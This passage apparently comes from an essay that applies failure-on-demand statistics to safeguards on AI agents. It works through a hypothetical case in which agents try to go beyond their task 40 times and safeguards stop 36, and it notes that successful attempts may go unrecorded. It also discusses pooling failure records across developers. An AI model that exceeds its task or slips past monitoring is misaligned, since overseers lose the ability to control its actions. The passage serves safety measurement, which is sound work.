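Suppose a developer records 200,000 agent runs with its safeguards on. Agents try to go beyond their task 40 times, and the safeguards stop 36 of them. The demand rate is one in 5,000 runs and the PFD is 0.1. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the PFD is about 0.03 to 0.24. The interval is wide, but it comes from real use, and another year of records would narrow it.

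The last item on the list could change the answer considerably, because stopped attempts leave an alert but successful ones may leave no record. If planted cases show that staff find only half of the successful attempts, there were probably about eight rather than four, and the PFD would be 8 in 44, or 18%. A developer that improved its searches would find more failures, so its safeguards would seem to get worse.

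Changes to the safeguards also limit how much data anyone can combine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of the company's internal agents since the July disclosures. Runs from before and after such a change belong in separate groups, as do runs of different models. One company may then have too few cases in each group. Oil companies pool their equipment records to address the same problem. To do this, AI developers would need a shared definition of an attempt and a data holder that competitors trusted with records of their failures.

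Pooled records would immediately show that three companies used the same contractor. The records would work best for agents that go beyond their instructions by accident or through persistence, because those demands arise in the developer's own systems, where it can log every run. For deliberate misuse, which is harder to count, the jailbreak records suggested for classifiers would probably be more useful than a failure rate.
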